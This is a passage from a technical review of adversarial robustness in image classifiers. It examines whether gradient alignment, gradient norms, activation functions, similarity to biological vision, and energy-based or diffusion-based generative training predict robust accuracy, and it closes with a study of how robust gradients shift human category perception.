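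Pooling ordinary and robustly trained networks can also make a score look better than it is. If half of the networks have ordinary training and almost no robust accuracy, any property that separates them from the robust half will correlate strongly with robust accuracy, even if it cannot rank the robust networks. Local gradient consistency may be such a property. It is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradients at slightly perturbed copies of it. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports values of about 0.98 to 1.00 for robust models, 0.85 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Ordinary networks of both kinds have 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budgets, yet their consistency differs by 0.21. The measure detects robust training well, but the robust models' values are within 0.02 of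 each other, which makes it hard to tell which of them is more robust.

### Within one architecture

The evidence for a link within one architecture is fairly good. Srinivas and colleagues found that as robust training got stronger, the similarity between a ResNet-18's gradient and a diffusion model's score rose and then fell. Etmann and colleagues found that the gradient's median alignment with the image also rose in ResNet-50s. Shah and colleagues found that DiffROAR, which tests whether the pixels with large gradients are the informative ones, also rose on all four of their datasets.

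The size of the gradient also changes regularly with the training budget. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several L-infinity budgets, keeping weight decay fixed, and measured the L1 norm of the input gradient (the sum of its absolute values). The norm was much lower even at budgets small enough to leave accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. Results from five random seeds were nearly identical, so such differences within an architecture are unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs. Published ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet showed the same trend.

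Lunk and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They studied two-class problems, networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and a close variant of adversarial training combined with weight decay. They proved that as the training set and the network grow, and the budget and weight decay shrink at matched rates, the trained networks approach an optimal classifier. Among all the optimal classifiers that such networks can represent, it is one that minimises

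average L1 norm of the gradient + α · complexity,

where α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. The complexity of a classifier is the smallest total weight size with which a network of this kind can represent it. The L1 norm appears because it limits the effect of a small L-infinity attack.

The complexity term is specific to this network design, and a transformer would need a different one. The theorem therefore helps explain why robust training shrinks the gradient within one design, but it does not predict that the design with the smaller gradient will be more robust.

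The link also weakens when researchers change the training method, not just its strength. Among the robust Swin-B transformers that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained, the one whose saliency map best matched the image's edges was the least robust.

One other property, local linearity error, did rank the ordinary, gradient-penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks in the right order. It compares the loss at a random mixture of two perturbed copies of an image with the same mixture of the two separate losses, and is zero if the loss is linear in that neighbourhood. The error averaged 0.0036 for the ordinary network, 0.000019 for the gradient-penalised one and 0.000008 for the adversarially trained one. Its standard deviation across images exceeded its average for every network, so it would be a noisy way to rank networks that are close in robustness. Its advantage over a gradient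 taken at the clean image is that it covers the region where the attack operates.

### Gradient norms of six networks

The size of the gradient is about the simplest predictor of robustness one can compute, and an alignment score should at least do better than it does. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the L1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images for ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three architectures. Swin-L is a larger version of Swin-B. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and splits the average norm by whether ten steps of PGD fooled the network:

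| Network | Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Average norm | Norm where PGD failed | Norm where PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.35% | 0.00% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 84.84% | 0.00% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
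| Swin-L | Ordinary | 86.13% | 0.00% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

Adversarially trained networks have average norms 53 to 104 times smaller than ordinary networks of the same architecture, so the norm easily separates the two groups. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues add that people can tell the groups apart by eye, because the robust networks' loss gradients resemble the image and one another, whatever the architecture.

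Ranking networks within a group is harder. Among the ordinary networks, Swin-B's average norm is 60% larger than Swin-L's, but both have 0% robust accuracy at this budget. A smaller budget might reveal a difference in their robustness.

Ranking the three adversarially trained networks by norm gives the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random order of three networks would match one time in six. The ResNet-50 and the Swins also come from different research groups, which used different training recipes. Ranking the networks by accuracy without any attack gives the same order too.

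That last match is probably not a coincidence. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, so misclassified images raise the average norm. In the adversarially trained Swin-B, the gradients on misclassified clean images were mostly large. The ResNet-50 misclassifies 36% of clean images and the Swin-B 23%.

The split columns allow a rough check of how much this matters. PGD succeeded on 60% of images for the robust ResNet-50 and 41% for the robust Swin-B, counting images misclassified before the attack. If the ResNet-50 had also failed on 41% of images, with its norms in the two columns unchanged, its average would have been 42.4 instead of 56.8, closing about three-quarters of the gap to Swin-B. So most of the difference in average norm between these two architectures comes from how many images each gets wrong, with or without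 an attack, rather than from typical gradients on the images each gets right.

Within each robust network, the images that resisted PGD had gradient norms 7 to 11 times smaller than those that did not. But the smallest norm in the table, 0.03, came from an ordinary ResNet-50, on the 0.25% of images where PGD failed. AutoAttack fooled the network on those images. The network was probably so confident about these images that its loss gradient had almost vanished.

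### Why the activation function matters

Architecture also affects which training methods work. Activation functions are the simple non-linear functions between a network's layers. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually. ResNets normally use ReLU, while modern vision transformers use smooth functions.

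To isolate the effect of this choice, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU with GeLU or SiLU. The replacement destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it briefly, and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. They then trained one copy of each network with gradient-norm regularization and another with adversarial training, using the same recipe throughout:

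| Training | Activation | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm regularization | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient-norm regularization | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient-norm regularization | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by about 23 percentage points under gradient-norm regularization but by only 1 or 2 points under adversarial training. The ReLU network with this regularization also lost most of its accuracy on clean images, so it had failed to train rather than traded accuracy for robustness.

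The cause lies in how training reduces the penalty. To make the input gradient smaller, gradient descent uses the rate at which that gradient changes with the weights. For example, suppose a single unit computes the activation of 2x − 1, at x = 1. With ReLU, the unit's slope with respect to x is 2. Changing the constant from −1 to −1.1 leaves the slope at 2, so the penalty does not move the constant, even though the slope would drop to 0 if the constant fell below −2. With GeLU, the slope is 2.17 and the same change lowers it to 2.11, so training can move the unit step by step towards a flatter part of the curve.

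A ReLU network can still reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights, but this also weakens the signals it needs to classify images. Adversarial training avoids the difficulty because it minimizes the ordinary loss on perturbed images, which does not require differentiating an input gradient.

Penalizing a ReLU network's gradient at the training image also gives less protection at nearby inputs. A small step can switch some units on or off and change the gradient abruptly, so a gradient that is small at the image may be large a short distance away.

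Part of the difference in robustness between ResNet-50 and Swin-B comes from the activation function, not the transformer's attention mechanism. With gradient-norm regularization, a standard ResNet-50 reaches a robust accuracy of about 7% and Swin-B about 52%, but replacing the ResNet-50's ReLU with GeLU raises its robust accuracy to 30%. That is 92% of what adversarial training gives the same network, the same proportion as for Swin-B. The remaining gap could come from attention, Swin-B's larger size or its longer training.

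Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight, and a low initial learning rate. Without them, training with a strong enough penalty collapsed even in smooth networks. Earlier studies may therefore have found gradient penalties ineffective on large datasets because of the limits of ReLU and of their optimisers. The experiment did not include alignment scores for the six ResNets, so it is unclear whether those scores would have followed the differences in robust accuracy.

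### A survey of 283 networks

In a much broader comparison, Linsley and colleagues attacked 283 ImageNet networks, including 127 convolutional networks and 123 vision transformers. Most of the 283 were published networks with ordinary training. They used 1,000 images, each from a different class, for which they had human importance maps.

They measured each network's perturbation tolerance and adversarial alignment. Perturbation tolerance is the average L2 size of the smallest attack they could find that changed the network's answer. Adversarial alignment is the average rank correlation between those attacks and the human importance maps. It describes the attack rather than the gradient itself, but the attacks used only three PGD steps, so they stay close to the loss gradient at the image.

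Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to tolerate larger perturbations (rank correlation 0.70) but align less with the human maps (rank correlation −0.53). The most accurate network, a very large transformer with 89.57% accuracy, had an alignment of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to fall outside the regions that people use. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38. On average, transformers tolerated larger perturbations than convolutional networks but were less aligned with the human maps.

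If these measurements are right, alignment with people is a poor guide to which architecture is more robust, and the better-aligned architecture may even be the less robust one. Linsley and colleagues describe a trade-off in which networks were either tolerant and poorly aligned or less tolerant and moderately aligned. They plot this trade-off but give no correlation between tolerance and alignment. The two correlations with accuracy do not determine it, because they are compatible with any value from −0.98 to 0.23. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s and networks trained on the human maps with the neural harmonizer were partial exceptions, with high tolerance and moderate alignment. Changing a network's training can thus have a different effect from changing its architecture.

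But the most serious weakness of the tolerance figures is that they come from a three-step attack, which may overstate tolerance more for some architectures than for others. In tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ten steps of PGD left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 0.25% accuracy, Swin-B with 2.77% and Swin-L with 2.07%, whereas AutoAttack reduced all three to zero. The weaker attack made the transformers look about ten times as robust as the ResNet, and Linsley and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

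The AutoAttack results also cast doubt on their suggestion that larger and more accurate networks may become as robust as networks trained for robustness. Even at a perturbation budget of 1/255, an ordinary Swin-B had 0% accuracy under the attack, while an adversarially trained one had 72.46%.

Another weakness is that a network's average tolerance includes images it misclassifies before any attack. In the algorithm that Linsley and colleagues published, the search for the smallest successful attack on such an image ends near zero. If two networks tolerated the same perturbation of size 10 on every image they classified correctly, the one with 90% accuracy would have an average tolerance of about 9 and the one with 79% accuracy an average of about 7.9. Some of the correlation between accuracy and tolerance is therefore built into the measure.

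Image size may also contribute. The most accurate transformer takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, while many other networks take 224 by 224. The same change to every pixel has an L2 length 1.5 times as large in the bigger image. Linsley and colleagues preprocessed images using each network's own procedure before attacking them, and do not mention correcting for the difference in size.

In the survey's favour, Linsley and colleagues repeated the measurements with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower and stronger method, on 50 convolutional networks, 50 transformers and 100 images. The rank correlation between results under the two attacks was 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment. The ordering by tolerance is therefore not just an artefact of three-step PGD, although it changes a good deal with the attack. The ordering by alignment seems more reliable.

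Finally, the 283 networks include 28 versions of one transformer design, XCiT, and 22 of one convolutional design, RegNet. The number of distinct designs is therefore much smaller than 283, and results from networks that share a design are not independent evidence. The correlation within each design would show whether accuracy and alignment also diverge when the architecture stays the same.

### Likeness to biological vision and robustness

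Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, used AutoAttack instead of the weak attack, with L-infinity budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. At the usual budget of 4/255, most ordinary networks would have had no accuracy left to compare.

Their 118 networks came from Brain-Score, a library that compares vision models with biological vision. Its 106 benchmarks fall into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, behavioural ones compare its responses with people's, and engineering ones test its performance on distorted or unfamiliar images. Hoak and colleagues averaged the benchmarks in each group and measured how much of the variation in robust accuracy the average explained:

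| Benchmarks | Most variance explained | Equivalent correlation | Budgets with a significant relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | 0.36 | All three |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.27 | Smallest only |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.52 | Two smallest |

None of these averages would help much in choosing the more robust of two networks. The best predictor among them, engineering performance, has the least to do with similarity to biological vision.

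Some individual benchmarks did better. The strongest positive correlations included those for two benchmarks that compare activations with the responses of early visual areas to textures, and for several that use images with conflicting cues, such as an object with the shape of one class and the texture of another. Hoak and colleagues interpret the cue-conflict results inconsistently. They conclude that networks that rely more on texture than on shape tend to be more robust, but they also say that these benchmarks give higher scores to networks that classify by shape. A positive correlation would then mean that networks that rely more on shape tend to be more robust.

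Picking the best of 106 benchmarks also makes chance findings likely. With 118 networks, any correlation above about 0.18 passes the usual 5% significance test, so we would expect about five of 106 unrelated benchmarks to pass by chance. Several of the most strongly correlated benchmarks concern shape and texture, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the finding needs to be tested on new networks.

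Hoak and colleagues left out seven networks with a first layer designed to imitate the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. They suspect that gradient masking explains earlier reports that these networks are robust. If so, some of the previous evidence that brain-like networks are more robust came from attacks that failed.

Brain-Score does not measure input gradients, so these results are only indirect evidence about perceptually aligned gradients. They do show that "alignment" with biological vision is more than one property, because a network can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Whether alignment appears to predict robustness therefore depends on the benchmark. Even among 17 highly robust networks, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found no significant relation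 between robust accuracy and agreement with human category choices.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would measure the similarity between input gradients and a diffusion model's score across a broad set of robust architectures. Srinivas and colleagues used only ResNet-18s, so their results concern the link within one architecture.

The nearest substitute is Wang and colleagues' edge-matching measure, which ranked most pairs among 38 models in the same order as standard attacks did. This is the best evidence that a gradient measure can rank different models. But the percentage is pooled over all pairs, so it doesn't show how well the measure ranks the difficult ones, which are networks of different architectures with similar training and similar robust accuracy.

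Other results are less encouraging. Ganz and colleagues trained four kinds of network (ResNet, vision transformer, VGG and MLP-Mixer) to match the same kind of score-based gradients, and their robust accuracies at an L2 budget of 0.5 ranged from 36% to 61%. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* compared predictors of how well an attacker could reconstruct training images from 48 classifiers. The fit on the test set was 0.60 to 0.74 for robustness but only 0.09 for gradient alignment.

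Some measures may also need adjusting before they can be used to compare architectures. Shah and colleagues found that DiffROAR was less consistent across architectures when they skipped the retraining step, especially when few pixels remained visible. A similarity score could have the same problem if, for example, splitting the image into patches left a visible grid in a transformer's gradient.

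Published robust networks differ in training data, size and method as well as architecture. A cleaner experiment than comparing them would train four or five architectures on the same data, each at several budgets and with several random seeds, and measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Researchers could then fit the relation between similarity and robust accuracy on all but one architecture and use it to predict the robust accuracy of the one left out. If the prediction were no better than one based on gradient size and accuracy without attack, the similarity score would add nothing to a comparison of architectures, even if it closely followed robustness within each one.

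## Classifiers that are also generative models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a network for robustness or for a particular kind of gradient, and any resemblance to a generative model was a by-product. Researchers can instead train a single network both to classify images and to model how probable they are. If generative structure is enough to make a classifier robust, such a network should resist attacks without having been trained on them.

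### Training a joint energy-based model

Under the energy-based reading of the logits, every classifier already defines a density over images, but ordinary training ignores it. Grathwohl and colleagues train this density as well, by splitting the objective into two terms:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The first term is minus the usual cross-entropy. The second contains the constant Z, which nobody can compute, but its gradient with respect to the network's weights does not require Z:

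gradient of log p(x) = average over the model's own samples x′ of [ gradient of E(x′) ] − gradient of E(x).

Here E(x) = −log(sum over y of exp(logit y)) is the energy of the image. A training step in this direction lowers the energy of a real image and raises the energy of images the model generates. The two effects cancel on average once the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

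To generate the samples, Grathwohl and colleagues follow the energy gradient downhill with added noise, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

x ← x − (α/2) · gradient of E(x) + Gaussian noise of variance α.

They took 20 such steps for every update of the weights, starting from pure noise 5% of the time and otherwise from images saved in earlier rounds. They also set the noise separately from the step size. For their step size, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, on pixel values between −1 and 1, but they used 0.01. Their sampler is therefore close to plain gradient descent on the energy, and rather like a PGD attack.

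This training is slow and unstable. It is slow because each sampling step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Grathwohl and colleagues' runs regularly diverged, and they had to restart them with a lower learning rate or more regularization. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, attribute the instability to the sharp peaks in the density of real images, which guide the sampler poorly in the regions between them.

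The resulting joint energy-based model (JEM) reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture trained only to classify. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better, was 38.4. Splitting the objective into log p(x|y) + log p(y) instead reduced accuracy to 30.1%, probably because the cross-entropy no longer trained the class probabilities directly.

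### Robustness without training on attacks

An earlier result suggested that this kind of training improves robustness. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, trained an energy-based model on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Under L-infinity budgets above about 13/255, it was more accurate than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But its accuracy on clean images was only 49.6%. It also refined each image with ten sampling steps before classifying it, and the attack did not backpropagate through those steps.

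Grathwohl and colleagues gave their attacker that gradient, averaged over several runs because the refinement is random. Their model was still considerably more robust than an ordinary network, even without refinement. This held under both L2 and L-infinity attacks, although at many budgets the model was less robust than adversarially trained networks. They also started from noise and changed the pixels until each classifier labeled the image a car with more than 90% confidence. The images made with the ordinary network were unstructured noise, whereas those made with the JEM contained parts of cars. So the JEM's gradients seem to be aligned in the sense of generation.

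JEM looks much less robust under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues report that the original JEM keeps 4.28% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 50% to 56% for nine published adversarial training methods. A later version, JEM++, keeps 41.06%, although its images are hardly better (FID 37.12). The version with the highest clean accuracy in their comparison (96.03%) has by far the best images (FID 17.38) but keeps only 29.63% under attack. Image quality is evidently a poor guide to robustness, and something else in the training procedures must account for the nearly tenfold difference in robust accuracy between JEM and JEM++.

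### The attack as a sampling step

Adversarial training also alternates between changing images with gradient steps and updating the network on the changed images. Grathwohl and colleagues noted the resemblance, and Zhu, Ma and colleagues developed it in terms of energy in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021).

An attack typically raises the energy of the correct label, E(x, y) = −logit y, and lowers the energy of a rival label. The training update then lowers the correct label's energy and raises the rival's at the attacked image. For the rival class, this is the same cycle as in a joint energy-based model, where training follows the gradient to an image with low energy and then raises the energy there.

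The three-pixel classifier shows one round of this. Give it the logits z/2 for "cat" and −z/2 for "dog":

| | z | Energy of "cat" | Energy of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| After the attack | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The attack has lowered the "dog" energy by 0.15, just as a sampler lowers it to generate images of dogs. Training on the attacked image with the label "cat" raises the "dog" energy again.

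Adversarial training differs from energy-based training in two ways. First, an attack starts at a real image and stays within a small budget, whereas a sampler can start from noise, so adversarial training shapes the energy only near real images. Second, adversarial training controls only the differences between energies, so the shift objection applies to it as it does to ordinary training. If an adversarially trained network gives real images a higher density than noise, the reason must lie in its architecture or in the course of training.

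### Adding attacks to energy-based training

Zhu and colleagues proposed JEAT, which removes the second difference. It replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the joint energy E(x, y), which the attack and the image generator also use. Of the four classifiers they compared, the one trained with JEAT had the flattest energy around the images.

Mirza and colleagues (2024) took a different route. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, their method, WEAT, reinterprets TRADES, a form of adversarial training, as an energy-based model. Jiang and colleagues' own method, EB-JDAT, adds two terms to the training of a JEM. One is the cross-entropy on attacked images. The other comes from an attack that looks for the highest energy within 8/255 of a real image, after which the update reduces the gap in energy between the two. Their results on CIFAR-10 cover all of these methods:

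| Model | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack, 8/255 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| JEM++ | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 |
| WEAT | 83.36% | 49.02% | 30.74 |
| EB-JDAT, built on JEM++ | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |
| EB-JDAT, built on SADAJEM, another JEM variant | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

The FID depends on the sampler as well as the network. WEAT's FID rises from 30.74 to 177.92 if sampling starts from the same kind of images used for JEM++.

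EB-JDAT appears to combine good accuracy, robustness and image quality, but an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues switched its terms on one at a time suggests that the generative term contributes nothing to the robustness:

| Terms in training | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| The same, plus the energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
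| The same, plus the density of real images | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

Training on attacked images gives nearly all of the robustness, and reducing the energy gap adds less than two points. Modelling the density of real images then improves the generated images slightly and leaves robust accuracy unchanged. Reducing the energy gap improves the generated images much more, but the first network collapsed during training, which may have worsened its FID.

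The robust accuracies themselves may be too high. The first row is ordinary adversarial training, yet it beats all nine published methods in the comparison by at least seven points. FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, found almost no adversarial examples for the EB-JDAT network built on JEM++, leaving its accuracy at 90.52%. In the main comparison, AutoAttack lowered this network's accuracy only 0.1 points further than 20-step PGD did, compared with a median of 4.6 points for the nine other methods. But accuracy fell to 2.29% at a budget of 32/255, and 50 attack steps lowered accuracy hardly more than 20 did, so severe gradient masking is unlikely. An attack designed for this defence would give a more reliable figure.

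Jiang and colleagues explain robustness by the energy gap between clean and attacked images, which averaged 10.18 for an ordinary network, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 for standard adversarial training. The networks with smaller gaps were more robust, but this is partly by construction, because an attack works by lowering the correct logit, which by definition raises the energy of the correct label. Multiplying all logits by ten would also make the gap ten times as large without changing any prediction.

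### Human alignment between the two objectives

A joint energy-based model also lets researchers vary how generative a network is while keeping its architecture fixed. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks on

α · (log-density of the image) + (1 − α) · (log-probability of the correct class),

with 11 values of α from 0 to 1. They rescaled the first term during training because the raw gradients of the two terms can differ in size by orders of magnitude.

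Networks with an intermediate α matched people best on all six tasks tested. The best value was 0.3 for matching the image regions that people find important and 0.8 for reproducing how people's labels vary on ambiguous pictures. It was about 0.5 to 0.6 for the other four: the similarity of distorted image patches, judgements of gloss, errors on altered photographs, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. At α = 0, the networks' maps of important regions were diffuse and fragmented. The maps were concentrated on the object at 0.3 and became less focused at higher values.

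All six peaks could fall between the extremes by chance. If α had no effect, each peak would fall there 9 times out of 11, and all six would do so about 30% of the time. A peak at α = 1 was also unlikely because a network trained with that value never learns the classes. The clustering of four peaks near the middle is better evidence, but the location of a peak still depends on what is measured. For example, the tendency to classify by shape rose steadily with α, but Chang Ortega and colleagues also counted accuracy when they located the peak for that task.

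The result supports a link between generative training and human-like vision. It doesn't show that the most human-like networks are also the hardest to attack, because none of the six tasks involved adversarial attacks and the ImageNet networks took an autoencoder's compressed codes as input instead of pixels.

### Choosing the class that best explains the image

A generative classifier models each class separately and picks the class under which the image is most likely, after allowing for how common each class is. Its logits estimate log p(x|y) + log p(y). If the estimates are exact, the gradient of each logit with respect to the image is the class's score, ∇ₓ log p(x|y), so the gradients align with a generative model by definition.

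Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built such classifiers from variational autoencoders. They reasoned that if adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, a classifier that measures how well an image fits each class should resist them. Their models were over 98% accurate on handwritten digits. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, two of the models that work directly on pixels were below 50%, so Li and colleagues attacked the pixel-based models only on aeroplanes and frogs from that dataset. The table gives results for the four generative designs under L-infinity attacks. SPSA estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs:

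| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 2.3% to 29.7% | 55.9% to 79.0% |
| Aeroplanes and frogs, 0.05 | 67.3% to 83.9% | 95.2% to 96.4% |

Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers were generally more robust than discriminative ones built from similar parts. PGD did more damage than SPSA or attacks transferred from other networks, which is evidence against gradient masking. But with perturbations of up to 0.3, most of the digit classifiers failed almost completely. The result for aeroplanes and frogs covers only two very different classes, and only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack.

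Li and colleagues built generative classifiers for all ten CIFAR-10 classes on the internal features of a pretrained VGG16 network instead of on pixels. These classifiers were about 90% accurate on clean images and clearly more robust than VGG16 to L-infinity attacks. Features from the ninth convolutional layer gave more robustness than features from a later layer. Li and colleagues do not claim robustness to all possible attacks.

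In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) worked directly on pixels and reached competitive accuracy on all ten classes by adding attacks to the training. Yin trained one network per class to give high outputs on images of that class and low outputs on images of other classes that an attacker had altered to raise the output. This is the simplest form of the energy cycle. The combined classifier had 88.12% accuracy on clean images and 72.27% under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 90.83% and 70.17% for an adversarially trained softmax classifier. Its generated images also had a better FID (50.38 against 61.84).

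The two-point lead under attack is uncertain because the classifiers were tested with different attacks. PGD on the cross-entropy is known to be too weak against this kind of generative classifier, so Yin raised the output of each wrong class in turn and kept the most successful result. That attack is not designed to lower the output of the correct class, so one that targeted the difference between the wrong and correct classes' outputs might do better.

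Diffusion classifiers apply the same idea with much better generative models. They add noise to the image, denoise it once for each class label, and choose the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* cites reports that such classifiers are adversarially robust, and that combining them with randomized smoothing gives certified guarantees. However, they require a lot of computation. With 100 noisy copies per class, one prediction would take 1,000 runs of the denoiser on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet.

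They are also hard to attack properly, because each prediction depends on random noise. A gradient computed for one draw of the noise may not help much against the next, so an attacker has to average over many draws. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimisation at prediction time, since attacks designed for them often succeed. A classifier built on the frozen internal features of a diffusion model had a reported robust accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack, but this accuracy fell to 17.3% when Huang, Chen and Lin averaged the gradient over the noise.

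### Diffusion features in adversarial training

Huang and colleagues found a more reliable use for these features. During adversarial training, a small extra network translates the classifier's features for an attacked image, and the loss rewards a high cosine similarity with the diffusion model's features for the original image plus a little noise. The diffusion model plays no part once training is over, so AutoAttack applies as usual. The gain was larger without synthetic training images than with them on CIFAR-10:

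| Dataset and network | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy without diffusion features | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |

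The L-infinity budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the benefit came just from training on noisy images. They trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images and used its features as the target. With 1 million synthetic images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% without any feature target, so learning to denoise seems to matter.

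They also compared the classifiers' input gradients by frequency, with broad shading at low frequencies and fine texture at high ones. Matching diffusion features made the gradient smaller overall, with the largest reduction at low frequencies, where most of the sensitivity was. Matching the noisy-image classifier increased sensitivity at middle and high frequencies. Only the second result clearly shows a change in the kind of detail the network responds to, because shrinking the gradient uniformly could also produce the first. If a gradient has strength 10 at low frequencies and 1 at high ones, shrinking everything by 10% removes 1.0 from the first and 0.1 from the second but leaves their ratio unchanged.

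### Whether an accurate density is enough

The two-feature example shows that even a perfect generative model need not give a robust classifier. In that example, a generative classifier that used the true class densities would be Bayes-optimal, but it would be much easier to attack than the classifier that is optimal for noisy data. Diffusion classifiers compare classes on noisy copies of the image, so some of their robustness may come from the noise rather than from an accurate density.

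Real images probably contain fragile features too, as the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues with mislabelled images suggest. A generative model that captured every detail of the data would include these features, so beyond some point, a more accurate generative model could make a classifier easier to attack. The JEM variant with the best images was less robust than JEM++, though a single pair of models is little evidence. Generative training can help, as the diffusion features do, but so far the classifiers with high robust accuracy under AutoAttack have also been trained on attacked images or with direct constraints on their gradients.

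## Do people see what robust classifiers respond to?

To call gradients "perceptually aligned" is to make a claim about people, but most of the evidence so far compares gradients with photographs, edges or generative models. Linsley and colleagues compared attacks with maps of the regions that people find important, and Bordt and colleagues asked people which gradient maps looked more structured. Neither experiment tested whether changing an image along a robust network's gradient changes what people see in it.

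### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran this test with nine animal categories, such as dog, frog and crab. They started from ImageNet photographs and changed them in many steps along the loss gradient of a ResNet-50, limiting the L2 norm of the total change. Some changes were meant to push the network away from the correct category, and others towards a chosen one. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of the nine categories.

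The main results are for a budget of 30. On a 224-by-224 colour image, this is a typical change of about 20 grey levels in each value. It is less than a quarter of the distance between two typical ImageNet photographs (about 130). Random noise of this size hardly affects people's answers.

Changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people either. But when the network had been adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of the time people no longer gave the original category. Someone guessing at random among nine categories would also miss it 89% of the time, so this result alone doesn't show whether people saw a different animal or couldn't recognise the picture.

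After the targeted changes, people chose the network's target category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. The targeted changes also worked on pictures from the internet and social media (55%) and on pure noise (70%), although the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

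How much a network influenced people's choices depended on the strength and type of its robust training. The network trained with a budget of 3 had the most influence, one trained with a budget of 10 had slightly less, and one trained with a budget of 1 had much less. This fits the finding of Srinivas and colleagues that gradients look best at an intermediate strength, though three strengths are too few to locate a peak. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks shifted people's choices significantly less than those trained against L2 attacks.

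People were also less sensitive than the networks. A change typically had to be about twice as large for people to be disrupted as often as a second robust network, which was trained in the same way from a different random start.

This is good evidence that robust gradients are aligned in the generative sense, meaning that following them produces images people recognise as the target. *L-WISE* (2024) describes a practical use of this effect. People learning unfamiliar categories did better on unmodified test pictures after training on pictures selected and enhanced with a robust network. Part of that gain may come from the selection rather than the enhancement.

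However, Gaziv and colleagues tested only changes to which the network responds strongly, so their method can't find changes that people would notice but the network ignores.

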